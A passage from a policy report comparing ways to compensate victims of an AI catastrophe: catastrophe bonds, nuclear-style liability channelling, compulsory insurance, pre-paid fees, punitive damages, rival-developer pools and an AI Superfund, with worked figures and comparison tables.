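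The bond's advantage is that investors pay before the disaster. A compute provider, by contrast, might fail in the same crash as the developer. The contract would still have to reserve the money for victims, so that a bankrupt developer's other creditors could not claim part of it.

It is difficult to define the catastrophe that triggers a bond's payout. If the bond pays only after a court awards damages, victims may wait for years. It could pay much sooner after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of computing power, but that event might do no harm, and a disaster might happen without it. A third kind of bond would pay when losses across the industry passed a threshold. This avoids disputes over whose model was responsible, but it spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over the others.

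The AI Frontiers proposal would reward care by tying each developer's coupon to an independent safety rating. If a better rating cut the coupon from 14% to 10%, a developer with a $100 million share of the bonds would save $4 million a year. That would pay for some testing, but it would not persuade a large developer to delay a profitable model. The rating would also require the same inspections that insurers find difficult.

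Investors like hurricane bonds because storms have little to do with the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably bring down technology shares at the same time as a bond covering it, so buyers would want a higher coupon or would have to bet against those shares as protection. AI Frontiers suggests that a failure to sell the bonds would be a sign that the risk might be greater than developers had assumed. It might equally mean that investors did not know how to judge the risk.

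AI Frontiers estimates that five large developers each paying $10 million a year could initially support $350 million to $500 million of cover, and that the market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within several years. The table lists these estimates alongside the figures from CSIS and Trout.

| Source of cover | Amount ($ billion) | Share of a $125 billion loss (Katrina) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest specialist AI policies | 0.05 | 0.04% |
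| OpenAI's reported cover | up to 0.3 | 0.2% |
| First AI catastrophe bonds | 0.35 to 0.5 | 0.3% to 0.4% |
| Minimum under Trout's mandate | 2 | 1.6% |
| AI catastrophe bonds after several years | 3 to 5 | 2.4% to 4% |
| Most that any company can insure | 20 | 16% |

Even the largest of these sums would leave most of a Katrina-sized loss unpaid, and one big cloud company could contribute more than all of them combined. Insurance and bonds could do much more for the victims of a smaller disaster. If a developer with $50 million caused $1 billion of harm, a $500 million policy that paid on top of the developer's own money would raise victims' compensation from 5% of their losses to 55%.

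## Placing liability on developers alone and pooling the excess

Nuclear power has the same gap between the largest possible loss and the cover insurers will sell. To deal with it, US law holds a reactor's operator liable, protects the plant's suppliers, and makes every reactor owner pay towards a loss that exceeds the operator's insurance. Several scholars want similar rules for AI developers. Under the strictest version, compute providers, investors and lenders would owe victims nothing, and insurers, rival developers or the government would provide any money beyond the developer's own.

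### How the US pays for a nuclear accident

The nuclear law is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to the end of 2065. It makes the operator responsible for all damages that courts award to the public. After a severe release of radiation, the operator gives up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that it was careless. They can still sue a supplier, such as the maker of a faulty valve, but the operator's cover pays any award against the supplier. The effect is channelling, in which one party bears the whole liability.

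The table shows who pays for an accident at one large reactor. The amounts come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Order | Who pays | Up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The site's insurers | $500 million |
| 2 | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, about $158 million for each | $15 billion |
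| 3 | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge | $0.75 billion |
| 4 | Whoever Congress decides | no set amount |

An average site paid about $1.5 million for its insurance in 2025, or 0.3% of the limit. Reactor owners pay their part only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the full sum would take over six years to collect. If damages exceed the total of about $16.3 billion, Congress has to review the accident and take whatever action is necessary, as *Senate Report 109-99* explains. The Act does not specify where the extra money would come from.

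No American nuclear accident has led to claims beyond the first $500 million. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which produced the most claims, cost insurers about $71 million, including legal costs. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three reactors released radiation, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. A similar accident would exhaust the US system, whose limit in that case would be $47.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service.

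### Why suppliers asked for protection

Reactor makers told Congress in the 1950s that they could not risk losing their companies to a single accident. A 1957 federal study estimated that a worst-case accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, when insurers were offering about $60 million of coverage. Congress capped liability at $560 million and had the government cover $500 million of it. For large reactors, payments pooled among the owners have since replaced the government's share.

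Financiers still want the same protection. In July 2026 a $40 billion plan for small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama stalled because its Japanese lenders feared liability for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). US officials had assured them they would owe nothing but had not put it in writing.

Channelling also makes better use of scarce insurance. If an operator and nine suppliers could all be liable for the same accident, all ten would want cover. Insurers willing to risk $500 million on the plant might have to split that among ten policies of $50 million each. Victims would also have to work out which firm was at fault before they could collect.

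Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely those accidents are. If an accident at one reactor did $90 billion of damage, about $74 billion would exceed the cap. If the chance of such an accident were one in 100,000 each year, covering the excess would cost $740,000 a year, less than the $1.1 million that the owner of a single-reactor site now pays for insurance. If the chance were one in 10,000, it would cost $7.4 million a year.

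Channelling may also make suppliers less careful, since the maker of a faulty valve does not have to pay for an accident the valve causes. Japanese law puts all liability on the operator, so General Electric, which designed the Fukushima reactors, owed victims nothing. There is little direct evidence on suppliers' care, partly because regulators approve reactor designs in advance. But pollution rose when US law protected lenders and parent companies from liability, and a reactor's designer has more influence over its safety than a lender has over a factory's.

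### Trout's nuclear model for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes limited, strict and exclusive liability for developers of frontier models, along with compulsory insurance. The scheme would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the technical failure involved, or the target, such as a power grid.

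Trout would make developers strictly liable because they can usually prevent such harm most cheaply. Users can do less to prevent it as models become more autonomous, or when the developer knows much more about the model than they do. Holding only developers liable would reduce litigation and stop one event from triggering claims on many firms' insurance policies. It would also exempt a cloud host that had ignored repeated warnings about an AI model, whereas the strict-liability bill drafted as a template for US states would not.

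A developer that goes bankrupt already pays only what it has, so the cap spares it less than it appears to. If the law set the cap well above the developer's assets and required insurance, the developer would have more at stake than it does today. Trout doubts that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mainly discourage development.

Anthropic's fundraising has weakened this argument. With roughly $250 billion in cash, it might be able to pay more than $200 billion, so a cap at that level would protect its shareholders at victims' expense. A poorer developer would struggle to buy enough insurance. Trout later estimated that insurers could feasibly cover at most about $20 billion, so victims of a developer with $50 billion could collect about $70 billion, even if the law made the developer liable for $200 billion.

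Trout expects most of the safety benefit to come from the insurers. They would have to pool their money to cover such large risks, and a pool with no competitors could pay for safety research without rivals copying the results. The only pool that sells nuclear liability insurance in the United States sends specialised engineers to inspect plants. Reactor owners also have a mutual insurer, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. The institute once got a utility's two most senior executives dismissed by sending the company's board and the regulator warnings that the two had ignored.

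### Charging for a disaster before it happens

Some disasters would be too large for any insurer to cover. In the companion paper *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run and that the government take over their liability for such disasters in return. The fee would equal the expected harm, so a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster would cost the developer $1 billion. Because the developer would pay while solvent, it could not avoid the charge by going bankrupt later.

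The government would estimate the harm itself but survey experts, including the developers, about the probability. It would reward them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method favouring answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 30% of the experts put the risk above one in 10,000, but on average they had predicted that only 10% would. The 30% would each score the natural logarithm of 30/10, or about 1.1, and the other 70% would each score that of 70/90, or about −0.25. People tend to take their own opinion as a sign that others share it, so each expects the rest to underestimate how common their honest answer is.

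Developers would still gain by understating the risk, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's answers when setting its own fee. A harder problem is that the method rewards honesty rather than accuracy. If most experts made the same mistake, they would still be rewarded and the fee would be wrong.

Trout criticises the fees the government once charged nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's power output, which gave operators no reason to run it more safely. But he recommends basing the AI fee on effective compute, which is the amount of computing adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. Unless the survey also distinguished between developers, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one with the same effective compute. Part of the money would go to safety research, and the government would add more to projects that more developers supported.

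Under Weil's 2024 proposal, courts would instead add punitive damages when a model causes a modest harm that could have been a catastrophe. These damages would cover the risk of a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. For example, an AI agent might break into a laboratory's computers and do $10 million of damage. If the jury thought one such break-in in a thousand would lead to a $1 trillion disaster, it would add $1 billion. If it thought the chance was one in 100,000, it would add $10 million.

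Nobody has the data to determine which jury is right. Trout expects courts' estimates to be improvised and to vary widely, and thinks developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety work. He adds that harms closely related to the worst risks may be hard to find, and that the punitive awards may be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and a $1 billion award would be a hundred times the compensation.

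Inconsistent juries would matter less if their errors cancelled out, because a developer facing many cases would respond to the average award. But there is little reason to expect the average to be right, and near misses that hurt nobody produce no lawsuits. In an economic model by Y. Chen, charging more than the actual harm for ordinary AI accidents can make society better off, but regulation can limit extreme risks better.

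### Making rival developers pay the excess

The idea of pooling among AI companies is older than either of these. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) proposed guarantee schemes borrowed from financial regulation because courts might hold nobody liable for unforeseeable harm. Friedman instead addresses the case where a court has held a developer liable but the developer cannot pay in full. All the other frontier developers would then cover the rest. He models this on the state guaranty associations that make other insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer.

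Each rival's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. In the table, a developer that can pay $50 billion causes $300 billion of harm, and four rivals owe the remaining $250 billion. The risk weights and the rivals' resources are invented.

| Rival | Risk weight | Owes ($ billion) | Can pay before the catastrophe ($ billion) | Pays if the catastrophe halves that sum ($ billion) |
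|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| B | 30% | 75 | 150 | 75 |
| C | 20% | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 10% | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 100% | 250 | 395 | 197.5 |

If the catastrophe did not affect the rivals' finances, C and D would fall $30 billion short. A and B could cover the shortfall, since Friedman would hold the rivals jointly liable, and victims would receive everything they were owed. If the catastrophe halved what the rivals could pay, all four would pay everything they had and victims would still be owed $52.5 billion.

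A government might restrict every developer's models after a disaster, so the second outcome is a serious possibility. Tirole's argument for charging survivors assumes they are financially healthy, so it would not apply in that case. The nuclear scheme spreads the cost over 95 reactors and limits each year's payment. The rivals Friedman describes could similarly pay $25 billion a year for ten years, but victims would have to wait unless the government lent them the money.

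Friedman considers several rules for when rivals should start paying. The cleanest is to wait until the responsible developer has spent everything it can pay, which keeps its full $50 billion at risk. But he worries that bankruptcy might destroy a firm close to a safety breakthrough, or pass its staff and models to someone less scrupulous. The law could instead make rivals pay once the developer has paid a fixed sum, or let an official decide when they start. If that sum were $20 billion, the developer would have only $20 billion to lose, so cutting the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth $200 million to it instead of $500 million. Friedman would offset this weaker incentive by treating the rivals' payments as a loan that the developer must repay.

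His broader reply to the moral hazard objection is that the hazard already exists, because the public bears whatever a bankrupt developer cannot pay. His scheme would shift that cost to competitors, who could put pressure on a rival they thought had become reckless and would have more reason to do so.

That reason could be substantial. If the developer had a 1% chance each year of causing the $250 billion shortfall, a precaution that halved the risk would save the four rivals an average of $1.25 billion a year, of which A would save $500 million. If the precaution cost $700 million, it would be worth buying together, but no rival would pay for it alone, so they would need to agree to share the cost. The risk weights are a weaker incentive, because computing power and revenue mostly measure a developer's size, and a large developer could not lower its share by testing its models more thoroughly.

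### Whether competitors can police one another

Friedman imagines agreements on safety practices, outside audits and shared tools for detecting dangerous behaviour. Competitors that make agreements about their products risk breaking antitrust law. He thinks genuine safety agreements would be lawful under the "rule of reason", which has courts weigh an agreement's effects, but suggests that Congress include an exemption to remove any doubt.

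Ambitious agreements would probably need the exemption. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, because the rule of reason considers only effects on competition. Developers could probably share testing methods without much legal risk, but an agreement to delay any model that failed a joint test would restrict what customers could buy. That kind of agreement would also reduce the shared risk most.

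Trade secrets are another obstacle. When reactor owners set up their institute in 1979, most were regional monopolies that lost little by showing each other their plants, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers. A joint body of independent inspectors could protect the secrets, though established developers might use it to shut out newcomers. Ramakrishnan would instead give the power to investigate developers to government institutions or neutral experts, who would not need one competitor's permission to inspect another.

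### Frazier's AI Superfund and the climate laws it copies

Frazier (2024) proposes in *Building an AI Superfund* that states bill AI companies for the public costs of AI. If a state spent money recovering from cyberattacks made possible by advanced models, the models' developers would pay part of the cost. Large companies that replaced workers quickly would contribute to unemployment support. The money would go to governments rather than directly to victims.

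Frazier bases the proposal on Vermont's 2024 climate superfund law, which makes fossil fuel companies strictly liable for a share of the state's costs of adapting to climate change. The law covers companies responsible for more than a billion metric tons of greenhouse gases. Dividing the bill by emissions is reasonable because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. AI models are not interchangeable in this way. Dividing the bill by market share would make careful developers pay for a catastrophe caused entirely by a competitor's model. Making each developer pay only for its own models would leave the state with whatever a bankrupt developer owed. Frazier concedes that dividing the costs fairly and accurately is a "big if".

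The climate laws have been challenged in court. Inside Climate News' *As Vermont Defends Its Law to Make Fossil Fuel Firms Pay* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and the federal government both sued Vermont before the state had estimated its costs or chosen which companies to charge. The federal court in Vermont heard arguments in March 2026 but had not ruled by early September, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York's Climate Superfund Act*.

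Two judges have ruled against New York's similar law, which was meant to raise $75 billion over 25 years. On 31 August, a federal judge held that the Clean Air Act prevents states from charging for emissions beyond their borders, and that billing foreign producers would intrude on foreign policy. *Climate Superfund Ruling Limits New York Law* (Jones, 2026) reports that a second judge also held the law invalid on 23 September. The first ruling relied on an earlier appeals court decision that also binds the court in Vermont.

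On 5 October, the U.S. Supreme Court heard a case about whether local governments in Colorado can sue oil companies over climate damage (Associated Press, *U.S. Supreme Court weighs local governments’ climate change lawsuits*, 2026). *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm* (Winters, 2026) reports that the decision may not come until spring and could end every state's attempt to recover such costs.

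An AI Superfund would not conflict with the Clean Air Act, and Congress has passed no comparable law on AI. But the New York judge reasoned that an obligation to pay compensation can govern how companies behave. If Congress barred states from regulating AI development, as the June draft bill proposed, a court could treat a state's charge for past harm as regulation too.

### Comparing the schemes with extended liability

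The table compares how the main schemes would apply to a $300 billion catastrophe caused by a developer with $50 billion, assuming the developer's cloud host could pay $150 billion over several years.

| Scheme | Available for victims ($ billion) | Who gains by reducing the risk | Main disputes | Ease of collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host jointly liable | 200 | developer and host | fault, then contribution | good if the host has other income |
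| Host's share capped at $5 billion | 55 | developer, and host a little | whether the cap applies | good |
| Trout's compulsory insurance | up to 70 | developer and insurer | what caused the harm | good for the insured part |
| Trout's government fee | whatever the government pays | developer, if the fee reflects its conduct | size of the fee | good, if the government can pay |
| Friedman's pool | 247.5 to 300 | developer and rivals | risk weights | poor if all developers are in trouble |
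| Weil's punitive damages | 50 or less | developer | every award | good, because courts collect early |
| Frazier's AI Superfund | mainly repays the state | developer and large users | each company's share | poor if a liable company is bankrupt |

Friedman's pool raises the most in this example, but the result depends on the invented figures for the rivals. With only D as a rival, victims would get at most $55 billion. A cloud company that also earns money from retail or advertising is a safer source of compensation, as long as the responsible developer was its customer. Weil's damages could leave less for the victims of a catastrophe, because part of the developer's money would already have gone to people harmed in earlier incidents.

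The evidence on what makes firms careful, especially from Michigan's fuel tanks, favours charges that vary with a firm's conduct. A pool that charged developers only according to their size would probably do little to make them careful. The nuclear pool charges every large reactor the same, and its safety benefits seem to come from inspections rather than charges. Extended liability has much the same weakness where a supplier cannot see how its customer behaves.

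Channelling should save money on disputes, since victims have one defendant and no supplier has to sue another for contribution. At 18 Superfund sites, where liability was spread widely, about a third of private spending went on disputes. But courts must still decide whether an accident caused a particular person's illness, and the last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended only in 2003. Friedman's pool would need a formula that all developers accepted in advance, or rivals would spend years contesting their shares.

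Money set aside before a disaster works best for quick payment. After the Three Mile Island accident, insurance adjusters began giving evacuated families money for living expenses within days, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. A pool that collects only after the event cannot pay that quickly without borrowing. But a pool that collects in advance depends on Congress to keep the contributions going, and Congress let the Superfund taxes lapse for 26 years.

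Exclusive liability rules out charging suppliers, but Friedman's pool can be added to almost any liability rule, so the law could make the cloud host pay before the rivals did. In the example, the host's $150 billion would cut the rivals' bill from $250 billion to $100 billion, which they could pay even if the catastrophe had halved their resources.
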